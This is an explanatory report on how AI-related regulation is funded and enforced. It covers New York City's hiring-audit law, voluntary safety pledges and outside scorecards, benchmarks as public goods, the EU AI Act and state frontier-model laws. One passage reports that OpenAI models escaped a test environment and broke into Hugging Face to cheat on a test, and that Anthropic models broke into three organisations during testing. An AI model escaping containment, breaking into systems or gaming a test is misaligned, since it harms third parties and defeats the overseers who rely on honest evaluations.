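Some better-informed parties have reasons not to complain. Auditors know which clients withheld an audit report, but an auditor that complained to the city would soon lose clients. A company that paid for an audit might want the city to pursue rivals that did not, but it may not know which tools they use and may not want inspectors looking closely at its own audit.

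### Definitions, skills and money

Two complaints might be roughly the right number if most employers fall outside the law's narrow definition. Of the employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them, which is consistent with this explanation, but only 26 of 391 replied and the researchers could not check the answers. A narrow definition cannot explain why the department missed problems at the 32 companies, because they had already published audits under the law, and the department knew who they were and had their documents.

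For those companies, lack of expertise is a better explanation. *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025) states that her department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to fill the gap. Some of the audits would puzzle a non-specialist. Gerchick and colleagues found some in which the auditor had tested a tool on scores from a random number generator. But checking whether a company has posted a date takes no technical skill. The department could have asked the city's Office of Technology and Innovation for help with the rest, though the Comptroller found that it seldom did.

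The remaining explanations are money and priorities. The law passed in Bill de Blasio's last weeks as mayor, without a budget for the agency that had to apply it. This resembles Stigler's point that politicians can weaken a law by underfunding it, without amending it. Mayuga also described an "education-first approach", which suggests that the department was not eager to issue fines. Its refusal even to study the shortage of complaints could reflect a lack of staff or interest.

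Free riding by applicants best explains why the department received so few complaints, but it does not explain why the department did so little with the audits it already had. Scarce money, limited expertise and low priority seem to matter more to that second problem. The two problems reinforced each other, because the short-staffed department had a reason to rely on complaints, and the lack of complaints made the law look like a low priority.

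### A better-funded department

*Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has since expanded the department's budget and staff, and that the department now has a research and analytics division. Sam Levine, its commissioner since early 2026, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In a speech that autumn, Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

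More staff will help most if the department investigates without waiting for complaints. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives it no power to do so, while Timko and Schmidt say that the law allows proactive enforcement but the department rarely uses it. The text of the law does not require a complaint before a case can be brought, but it also gives no specific power to demand an employer's records. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas in consumer protection cases. If the department can also use them for hiring tools, it could find out how much weight an employer gives to a software score, which neither an applicant nor a student searching the web for 30 minutes can discover.

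## Voluntary commitments checked by outside groups

In 2023 and 2024, AI developers promised to test their models, guard them against theft and publish information about their risks. No government gave anyone the power to subpoena developers about these promises, as New York's department may be able to do with employers. The governments that announced the promises also appointed no monitor and set no penalty, so academics, nonprofits and volunteers have checked from outside whether the companies kept them.

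### What the companies promised

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments at the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an archive copy of the announcement, includes promises to have outside experts help test AI systems before release and to protect unreleased model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The first seven companies' commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so they did not apply to a company whose models never surpassed the best of mid-2023.

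In May 2024, sixteen companies made further commitments to the British and South Korean governments at a summit in Seoul. Nine of them had also signed the White House commitments. Under the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a frontier AI framework, a document on how it assesses and reduces severe risks, before the next summit in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable. A company would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below these thresholds. The companies would choose the thresholds themselves, with input from governments "as appropriate", and had only to explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part in checking them.

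### Grading from public documents

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two of the researchers separately answered every question for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers and settled the rest with their co-authors. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, Anthropic second with 80%, and Apple last with 13%.

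| White House commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated content | 92% |
| Report capabilities, limits and risks publicly | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share safety information | 53% |
| Test models, with outside help | 35% |
| Help to address society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 23% |

Some of these averages are unreliable. Companies that make no images or audio got full scores for marking them. For weight security, Wang and colleagues give 17% in one place and 23% in another, depending on whether Palantir is counted as meeting none of the three criteria or all of them.

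A zero means only that the researchers found no evidence. The companies had promised to publish evidence only in the commitment on public reporting, and a company that described its defences against theft in detail might help a thief. New York's researchers had the same difficulty with employers that posted no audit. High marks are ambiguous too. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, but they already had a commercial reason to advertise that.

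The Seoul commitments were easier to check in one respect, because outsiders could see whether a company had published a framework by the deadline. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, found that 10 of the 16 companies had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. It gave six companies an F and its highest grade, a B-, to Anthropic. Even the companies that had published frameworks tended to describe their thresholds vaguely.

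METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists the frameworks without grading them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve published frameworks ten months after the deadline, by which time four more companies had signed the commitments. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six signatories that had published no framework, including the French developer Mistral, and two others, IBM and Samsung, that had published something narrower.

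The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades safety practices more broadly. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the experts disagreed.

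The institute also sent the companies a survey to fill gaps in the public record. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond. Alibaba got a D- and the other three failed. Their silence may have lowered their grades, or they may have had little good to report. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises developers that release weights openly and leave customers to add their own safety controls. The institute has long campaigned for stronger action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of the reviewers share its concerns. A different panel might have weighed open release more favourably, though that doesn't make the grades wrong.

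### Who pays for the grading

Anyone can read these scorecards for free, so the people who make them bear the cost. A Stanford fellowship supported one of Wang's co-authors, and the paper names no other funder. The Index's reviewers volunteered. The creator of another scorecard describes it in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* as an "unincorporated, unfunded" one-person project. The Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute are nonprofits, but neither the press release on the Seoul grades nor the summary of the Index identifies the donors who paid for the work. This matters because a donor may have a stake in how a company scores.

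Free riding has not prevented outsiders from grading AI companies. A few people who care a great deal about AI risk have supplied the grades for everyone, much as the largest developer in the earlier example would pay for a whole inspection scheme. They have mostly done the cheap part of the job, which is reading published documents and takes only a small team. Only the company can let someone examine its security or its unreleased models, so more donations would pay for more reading but would not secure that access.

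### Tests that wear out

Outside graders also rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that good benchmarks are public goods. The maker pays experts to write and check the questions, while researchers, regulators and customers use the results.

In their model, *V*(*B*) is the value to society of a benchmark with validity *B*, meaning how well it tells models apart, and *C*(*I*) is the cost of investing an amount *I* in it. Society does best by maximising *V*(*B*) − *C*(*I*). The maker receives only a fraction *α* of the value, so it maximises

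*α* × *V*(*B*) − *C*(*I*)

and invests less. Suppose that a new set of questions would cost $400,000 to write and be worth $2 million to everyone who relied on the results. If the maker captures 15% of that value, it would gain $300,000, so it does not write them.

The maker also has to keep paying for new questions, because a question no longer distinguishes the leading models once they all answer it correctly. Questions are most informative when their difficulty is close to the limit of what the best models can do. Models reached superhuman scores on SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, within 18 months of its release. Replacement questions have to be harder, and fewer people can write them. On micro1, a platform that hires out professionals for AI training and evaluation, the hardest quarter of tasks carried a pay premium about 28 percentage points higher than the easiest quarter.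 This is decent evidence that hard questions are expensive, but it does not measure how far spending falls short. In the model, spending falls short because the maker is assumed to capture only part of the value.

Benchmarks are also imperfect public goods. If a developer trains its model on the published questions, the scores become less informative for everyone else. Keeping the questions secret slows the damage, but it also lets the maker charge for access, which turns the benchmark into a club good. Esposito and Zhang recommend secret questions, published procedures and steady public or quasi-public funding. Money from developers is a riskier substitute, because each developer gains if the benchmark favours what its own models do well.

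Anthropic (2026) has described how quick tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons became less useful for its own decisions once its models could pass most of them. The company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. The company also supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models become available before such studies finish.

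### Reputation as the only penalty

A company that breaks a voluntary promise pays no fine and risks only its reputation. The Future of Life Institute says it publishes its AI Safety Index to create "reputational pressure". Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the Index's survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, and that more than half now took part, after almost no interest at first. Tegmark is not a neutral judge, but the rise in participation suggests that some companies care about their reputations.

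A bad grade harms a developer only if somebody acts on it. Suppose a hospital learns that its AI supplier has broken a safety promise, and switching suppliers would cost $30,000. The hospital would pay the full amount, while everyone would benefit from any improvement in the supplier's behaviour. Losing one customer would probably not change that behaviour anyway. Customers therefore face the same second-order free-rider problem as the ten developers.

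Anthropic's promise to pause is a test of how well reputation can hold a company to a voluntary commitment. In 2023 the company published the first frontier AI framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It committed not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied pausing if they could not. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

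Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same danger threshold without equivalent protection.

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that it faces a collective action problem. If it paused while its rivals carried on, it argues, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also wrote that governments had moved slowly, that its thresholds had proved ambiguous, and that a single company might be unable to put the strongest safeguards in place. The research organisation RAND considers its own highest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible". The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold,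 because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

The company kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and a list of nonbinding safety goals. It previously planned for strong future safeguards that it could relax if competitors did not match them, but it now plans for weaker ones that it will strengthen if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. If every developer adopted this approach, each would wait for another to move first. They would also need reliable information about each other's safeguards, which nobody has the job of collecting.

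Critics saw the change as a broken promise. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that some outsiders now considered AI companies' safety commitments worthless. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and that Anthropic would be evaluating itself. They added that a company that blames a collective action problem ought to push harder for regulation. On balance, though, they preferred an honest retreat to a promise Anthropic would not have kept.

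The Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to restore the pause commitment, but the company's overall grade in the Index was C+ both before and after the change, and it remained in first place. The reviewers found that its closest rivals, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, which may partly explain why Anthropic's standing held. Anthropic may also have lost customers or recruits because of the change, but such losses would be hard to separate from the effects of its products and prices. A pause, by contrast, could have left it without a new model to sell for months.

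A company can also limit the damage from breaking a promise by withdrawing it before it has to be kept. If Anthropic had released a model in open breach of its pause commitment, it would have faced intense public scrutiny and perhaps action by regulators. Under the new policy, it can report publicly that the risk is unacceptably high and explain why it is going ahead anyway. Williams and Freund expect a much milder reaction to that. A company that never promised to pause has no change of mind to explain.

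### The case for voluntary promises

Companies can make promises much faster than legislatures can pass laws. In July 2023, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* that binding rules would take time and that the commitments offered some accountability in the meantime. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, said in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that they were a valuable first step but had to lead to binding regulation. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio took much the same view of the Seoul commitments in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

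A public promise also gives outsiders a standard that the company has accepted. Wang and colleagues took the wording of all 30 questions from the White House commitments, so a company with a low score could not easily object that they had made up the standard. But the wording was often too vague to settle what counted as compliance. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show compliance and require companies to publish it.

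Voluntary frameworks have also influenced the law. Within months of Anthropic publishing the first version of its policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and nine more companies have since published their own. California, New York and the European Union have drawn on these frameworks in requiring developers to write and publish one. This is good evidence that voluntary commitments can help bring about legal requirements. But publishing a framework costs far less than halting a profitable model, and leading developers have been retreating from promises to halt.

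Promises could also delay legislation by making it seem less urgent. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company appear to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing. The White House said in 2023 that it would pursue bipartisan legislation, and the companies intended their commitments to last until regulations on the same issues took effect. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that safety had yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level. It blamed a political shift towards competitiveness and economic growth, which could have stalled legislation even if no company had promised anything.

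## The EU AI Act and its divided enforcement

Under the European Union's AI Act, officials can demand documents, test models themselves and fine companies that refuse, whereas people who grade AI companies' voluntary commitments can read only what the companies publish. The Act became law in August 2024, and its rules have taken effect in stages since then. It splits enforcement between the EU and its 27 member states, so the EU budget and national treasuries each fund part of the work.

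### Who enforces what

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models and AI systems. A general-purpose model can perform many tasks, and developers can build it into many products. A system is a product that people use, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. Every developer of such a model must keep technical records, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks and loss of human control. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

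National authorities supervise most AI systems. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes some exceptions. Private testing companies called notified bodies check some products before sale.

| What needs checking | Who checks it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | AI Office | EU budget |
| Systems from the same company as the underlying model | AI Office | EU budget |
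| AI built into very large online platforms and search engines | AI Office | EU budget |
| Systems that EU institutions use | European Data Protection Supervisor | EU budget |
| Most other systems | National authorities | National budgets |
| Some high-risk products, before sale | Notified bodies | The company seeking approval |

Some countries divide enforcement further. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), France's consumer protection agency and broadcasting regulator both watch for manipulative AI, while its data protection authority covers most high-risk uses.

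High-risk uses include scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan and sorting CVs. The company that makes a CV-sorting tool assesses its own product, and a national authority may inspect it later. Notified bodies mainly check AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. Their certificates are valid throughout the EU, so a company could look for the most lenient body in any member state. As a safeguard, the Commission can investigate a notified body's competence and suspend it if the country that appointed it does nothing (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2024).

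### From questions to fines

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to compel developers of general-purpose models to cooperate. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the Office's powers as a sequence of escalating steps.

The Office can start by requesting documents and information. If the answers are inadequate, or if its panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. The developer must then provide access, including to source code if the Office asks for it.

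If the Office finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to comply, reduce the risk, or restrict or withdraw the model. A developer can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them legally binding, unlike the White House and Seoul promises, which companies could withdraw at will.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies if the developer ignores a request for information or refuses access to its model. The Act's lower ceiling of 1% applies only to misleading national authorities or notified bodies, although Christoph gives it for these refusals.

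Suppose that a developer with a turnover of €20 billion saves €20 million by skipping safety tests. The maximum fine is €600 million, so a 4% chance of paying it would be enough to deter the company. If the Commission typically imposed a tenth of the maximum, the chance would have to be at least one in three. Either way, the fines can be large enough to matter, unlike New York's for hiring software, but finding and proving the breaches is harder.

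### A unit of 36 people

Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that 36 people work in the unit that evaluates advanced models. This appears to be the AI Office's AI Safety unit, and the figure does not cover the whole Office. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told the European Parliament in a reply that the AI Safety unit had over 40 people and the Office more than 140, as Pisonero Hernández reported in June in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The two figures for the unit could differ because of different dates or ways of counting.

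A second unit handles regulation and compliance. The two units employ 71 people, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, and the Commission expects to add about 40 posts during 2027. These may be the 38 posts that McNeil (2026) described in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* just before enforcement began. If so, most of the new staff had not yet arrived when the Office gained its powers.

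Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts made the same request in an open letter, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). A staff of 160 would be more than four times the size of the AI Safety unit, though the comparison is loose because the compliance unit also works on these models.

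The AI Office has struggled with staffing as well as money. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* that the AI Safety unit had no permanent head from the Office's creation in June 2024 until December 2025. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that at least two employees had left for Britain's AI Safety Institute, which could ignore many civil service hiring rules and started with £100 million. The AI Office had €46.5 million. A larger budget would help less if the Office could not hire specialists quickly or keep them.

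### The first months of enforcement

According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*, the Office relied mainly on informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers before August 2026 and planned to continue them. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Mätzler's firm represents model developers and had found the Office very cooperative until then.

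*Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies. Some covered safety and others covered copyright and transparency, with particular attention to companies that had skipped voluntary talks or published no summary of their training data. The August requests show that the Office is checking companies before anyone has complained, which New York's department declined to do. The requests contrast with AI Founders' prediction that such a small team will enforce the rules mainly in response to complaints.

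The Office does also take complaints, through three confidential channels:

- Any person or company can report a suspected breach involving an AI system that the Office supervises.
- People who work with AI developers can report breaches through a whistleblower tool.
- Downstream providers, which build products on other companies' models, can report the developers of those models.

Reports from engineers and from companies that build products on a model could give the AI Office better information than New York's helpline produced. An engineer knows whether a safety test took place, and a company using the model may notice missing documentation long before a member of the public does. But both take a risk on behalf of everyone else, since the engineer may lose a career and the company may lose a supplier. The Office offers them confidentiality but no share of any fine.

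In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from "a company blog post". Developers of models with systemic risk have had to report serious incidents to the Office since August 2025. But the Office could not yet fine anyone in July, and it is unclear whether the breach met the Act's definition of a serious incident.

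Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during testing. In October, the Commission asked both companies for more detail, including whether the breaches had affected any organisation in the EU. By 6 December, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to open them in December or January.

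The Commission may lack the legal power to punish the companies. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research properly. If that argument fails, hiring more staff would not help the Commission in cases like these.

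A successful case might lead other developers to conclude that it is safer to stay silent, since both companies disclosed the breaches themselves. To prevent this, the Commission would have to punish concealment more severely than the breach itself, and it would need a way to discover what companies conceal.

The Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, in December 2023, months after its main rules took effect. That case, against X, led to a €120 million fine two years later. At the same pace, an AI case opened in January 2027 would end in early 2029, when the models involved may be long out of use.

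### One country pays, 27 benefit

A company that can legally sell an AI system in one EU country can generally sell it in all of them. A national authority that finds a dangerous system can order the company to fix or withdraw it, and must notify the other countries. Unless another country or the Commission objects within three months, all the other countries must restrict the system too. One country's inspection can therefore protect the whole single market, while that country's taxpayers pay for it.

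Suppose inspecting a hiring tool costs €300,000 and prevents €3 million in harm, spread evenly over the EU's population. Germany, with almost a fifth of the population, would gain about €560,000 and could justify paying for the whole inspection. A country with 2% of the population would gain only €60,000. If each country considers only its own residents, the small ones will leave inspections to Germany, and Germany would prefer that another large country, such as France, did them.

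Member states have been slow to prepare. They had until 2 August 2025 to appoint their authorities and name a single point of contact. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of a contact point, according to a European Parliament briefing that 高 cites. The Act also requires countries to give their authorities enough money and staff, and to report on both every two years. When enforcement began, the Commission was still saying that success would depend on countries properly appointing and adequately funding their authorities.

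### Data protection in Ireland

The EU's data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), shows what can happen when one country has to enforce a rule for the whole EU. Since 2018, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU base has led cross-border cases against it. Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok all have their main EU base in Ireland, so much of the work falls to the Irish Data Protection Commission. Irish taxpayers fund it, but only about 1% of the EU's population lives in Ireland.

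Complaints accumulated, and in 2021 the European Parliament called on the Commission to take legal action against Ireland for failing to enforce the law properly. Other countries' authorities also thought the Irish regulator was too lenient. In December 2020, the regulator proposed fining WhatsApp at most €50 million. The board of all the national authorities made it reconsider, and the final fine, in 2021, was €225 million.

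Free riding accounts for only part of this. Ireland also earns tax revenue and jobs from the companies it regulates, which would give it a reason to be lenient even if enforcement were free. The cases were also legally new, and the companies contested them at length. Ireland's record has improved. Its regulator's budget grew more than tenfold in the decade to 2023, and the regulator has imposed some of the largest fines under the law, including €1.2 billion on Meta. Pressure from other countries helped, since the board had to instruct the regulator to impose that fine.

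The AI Act avoids some of these problems by having the Commission supervise general-purpose models directly. Christoph argues that this prevents the fragmentation that slowed data protection enforcement across national authorities, some of them short of resources. A 2026 amendment, the AI Omnibus, also gave the AI Office sole charge of many systems whose developers also built the underlying models. This spares the host country the cost of supervising them but adds to the Office's workload. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, reported that the Office wanted 53 more people for this and related work.

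### Missing standards and deliberate delay

The Omnibus also postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules for stand-alone systems, such as CV-sorting tools, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the stand-alone rules would have applied.

Supporters of the delay say that companies could not yet know how to comply. The Act states general requirements, such as accuracy and human oversight, and relies on European standards bodies to turn them into technical specifications. Most of these standards were late, according to the *Joint Letter* in which Digital SME, an association of small technology companies, asked for more time. Inspectors, like companies, would have had difficulty deciding what counted as compliance.

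The delay was also a deliberate choice with broad political support. The European Parliament adopted its position on the delay by 569 votes to 45, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*. A legislature that openly postpones a rule because it wants simpler regulation is not free riding. The rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule.

This explains the postponed rules well, but the late appointments less well. A government does not need technical standards to name a contact point, and the bans on practices such as social scoring had applied since February 2025 and needed authorities to enforce them. Governments may have waited to see how the Omnibus would change their duties, or argued over which ministry would get the job.

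Free riding does not fully explain the late appointments either. Naming a contact point costs little, so a country saves little by not doing it. Germany, which has the most to gain from inspections, also missed the deadline. Ordinary legislative delay probably explains much of the lateness. National enforcement budgets would be a better test. If small countries still spend much less per resident than large ones once the high-risk rules apply, and income does not explain the difference, that would be strong evidence that they are relying on others.

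### The EU budget or a fee on companies

The AI Office largely avoids free riding between member states because the EU budget pays for it. Countries contribute to that budget mainly according to their national income, and none can stop paying for the Office while remaining a member. The Office does have to compete for money with everything else in the budget. Countries outside the EU still benefit for free when the Office makes a model safer, which is one reason for the EU to support a Finnish and Norwegian initiative for an international monitoring body.

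Under the DSA, the largest online platforms and search engines pay for their own supervision. Each year, the Commission estimates its costs and divides them among the companies by number of users, subject to a cap. Leaving aside adjustments for services that it supervised for only part of the year, company *i* first owes

*F*ᵢ = min(*C* × *u*ᵢ / *U*, 0.0005 × *N*ᵢ)

where *C* is the Commission's total cost, *u*ᵢ is the company's average number of monthly users in the EU, and *U* is the total for all the companies. *N*ᵢ is the company's worldwide net income in the previous year, or zero if it made a loss. No company pays more than 0.05% of its net income, and the Commission spreads any shortfall among companies that have not reached their caps.

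Suppose that the EU used this method to charge three AI developers a total of €30 million:

| Developer | Monthly EU users | Net income | Share by users | Cap | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 million | €80 billion | €10 million | €40 million | €28 million |
| B | 30 million | €4 billion | €6 million | €2 million | €2 million |
| C | 70 million | −€5 billion | €14 million | €0 | €0 |

Developer C has the most users and may need the most supervision, but pays nothing because it makes a loss. Developer A pays almost the entire bill. If A earned only €40 billion, its cap would be €20 million, and €8 million of the cost would remain unpaid. This problem is realistic for AI companies, which can attract huge numbers of users long before they make a profit. OpenAI, for example, lost billions of dollars in 2025.

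Meta has made the same objection to the DSA fee, complaining that loss-making companies with many users leave others to pay a disproportionate share. Meta and TikTok challenged their fees for 2023, and on 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions on procedural grounds. The Commission had set out its method for counting users in decisions addressed to individual companies, when it should have used a delegated act, a general regulation that the Parliament and member states can block.

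The court kept the fees in force for up to 12 months after its judgments became final, so the Commission could correct the error without first refunding the money. The Commission called the correction purely formal and said it would adopt the delegated act and then new fee decisions. The rulings did not change the cap, which is part of the DSA itself, so removing it would require new legislation.

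The fee has faults, but it brings in substantial sums. It was meant to raise about €45 million for 2024, close to the €46.5 million with which the AI Office started. Christoph notes that the DSA team had a larger staff than the AI Office, but the fee may not be the reason, since the team also drew on the Commission's long experience of competition cases.

An AI fee could avoid the problem of loss-making developers by basing the cap on turnover, as the AI Act already does for fines. If developer C had a turnover of €15 billion, a cap of 0.05% would let the EU charge it up to €7.5 million. The EU has not adopted such a fee for AI, but New York has decided to charge large developers for the cost of supervising them.

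## California and New York and how each funds enforcement

California and New York have given the developers of the most powerful AI models nearly the same duties, but California pays for enforcement from general tax revenue, while New York will bill the largest developers for it.

### Two laws with similar duties

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both cover frontier developers, which train models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million.

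A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, which cover incidents that could kill more than 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property. It must also report critical safety incidents and regularly send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. The main differences are these:

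| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who pays the state's monitoring costs | Taxpayers | Large developers | Large developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
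| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly from 2028 |

The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading, SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) estimates that the Office of Emergency Services may need a few million dollars a year for this work. The state Department of Justice might need at least a few hundred thousand more if it hires staff to bring cases. Both sums come from the General Fund, which also pays for much of the rest of state government.

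The Office of Emergency Services also prepares for earthquakes and other disasters. The governor proposed a 2026–27 budget of $3 billion and 1,914 positions for the office, according to the California State Senate. Monitoring AI developers would take roughly a thousandth of that money, so a legislature could easily fund it, or cut it without many people noticing.

### New York's charging clause

Section 1428 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* provides that large developers "shall be assessed in pro rata shares" to cover the cost of administering the act, including indirect costs such as a share of the department's rent. The department has charged other industries in a similar way. For example, a budget bill from the 2021–22 session, LegiScan's *NY A09008*, included assessments on the virtual-currency businesses the department regulates.

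A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its assessed share. If it fails to file, the office can fine it $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. If it fails to pay, the office can levy "an amount equal to the assessments owed". This could mean a penalty on top of the debt, which would double what the developer owes, or only the debt itself, in which case the developer would lose little by paying late.

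Either way, the office must publish a list of developers that have filed, so a developer can't drop out unnoticed, as the ten in the earlier example could.

However, the fee is for "administering" developers' obligations, so it may not pay for lawsuits over breaches of the main duties. The attorney general, who is separate from the Department of Financial Services, has to bring those cases.

The penalties are also modest. If a developer saves $20 million by skipping tests that its framework promises, then even at the maximum penalty, New York would need to prove eight violations to offset the gain, and California would need to prove 20.

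### Dividing a $10 million bill

The act does not define a pro rata share. Suppose that the office costs *C* = $10 million a year and that *n* = 5 large developers have to pay for it. The department could charge each of them *C*/*n*, which is $2 million. It could instead charge developer *i* in proportion to its revenue,

*C* × *R*ᵢ / *R*

where *R*ᵢ is that developer's revenue and *R* is the total for all of them. The table shows both methods, and what happens if a sixth developer, F, enters or if A leaves the state (fees in millions of dollars):

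| Developer | Revenue | Equal fee | Fee by revenue | F enters: equal | F enters: by revenue | A leaves: equal | A leaves: by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 billion | 2.00 | 6.00 | 1.67 | 5.96 | – | – |
| B | $25 billion | 2.00 | 2.50 | 1.67 | 2.49 | 2.50 | 6.25 |
| C | $10 billion | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.67 | 0.99 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| D | $4 billion | 2.00 | 0.40 | 1.67 | 0.40 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
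| E | $1 billion | 2.00 | 0.10 | 1.67 | 0.10 | 2.50 | 0.25 |
| F | $0.6 billion | – | – | 1.67 | 0.06 | – | – |

An equal split is hard on the new entrant, F, which pays 0.28% of its revenue, a hundred times A's rate. A company with revenue just below $500 million would pay nothing, so crossing the threshold would cost it $1.67 million.

Under the revenue formula, F pays about $60,000. If supervising F adds $1 million to the office's costs, F's fee rises to just $66,000 and its competitors pay nearly all of the increase.

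The revenue formula also makes the office dependent on A. If A leaves and the budget stays the same, the other four would pay two and a half times as much as before, which would give them a reason to lobby for a smaller office. Under an equal split, they would pay only a quarter more.

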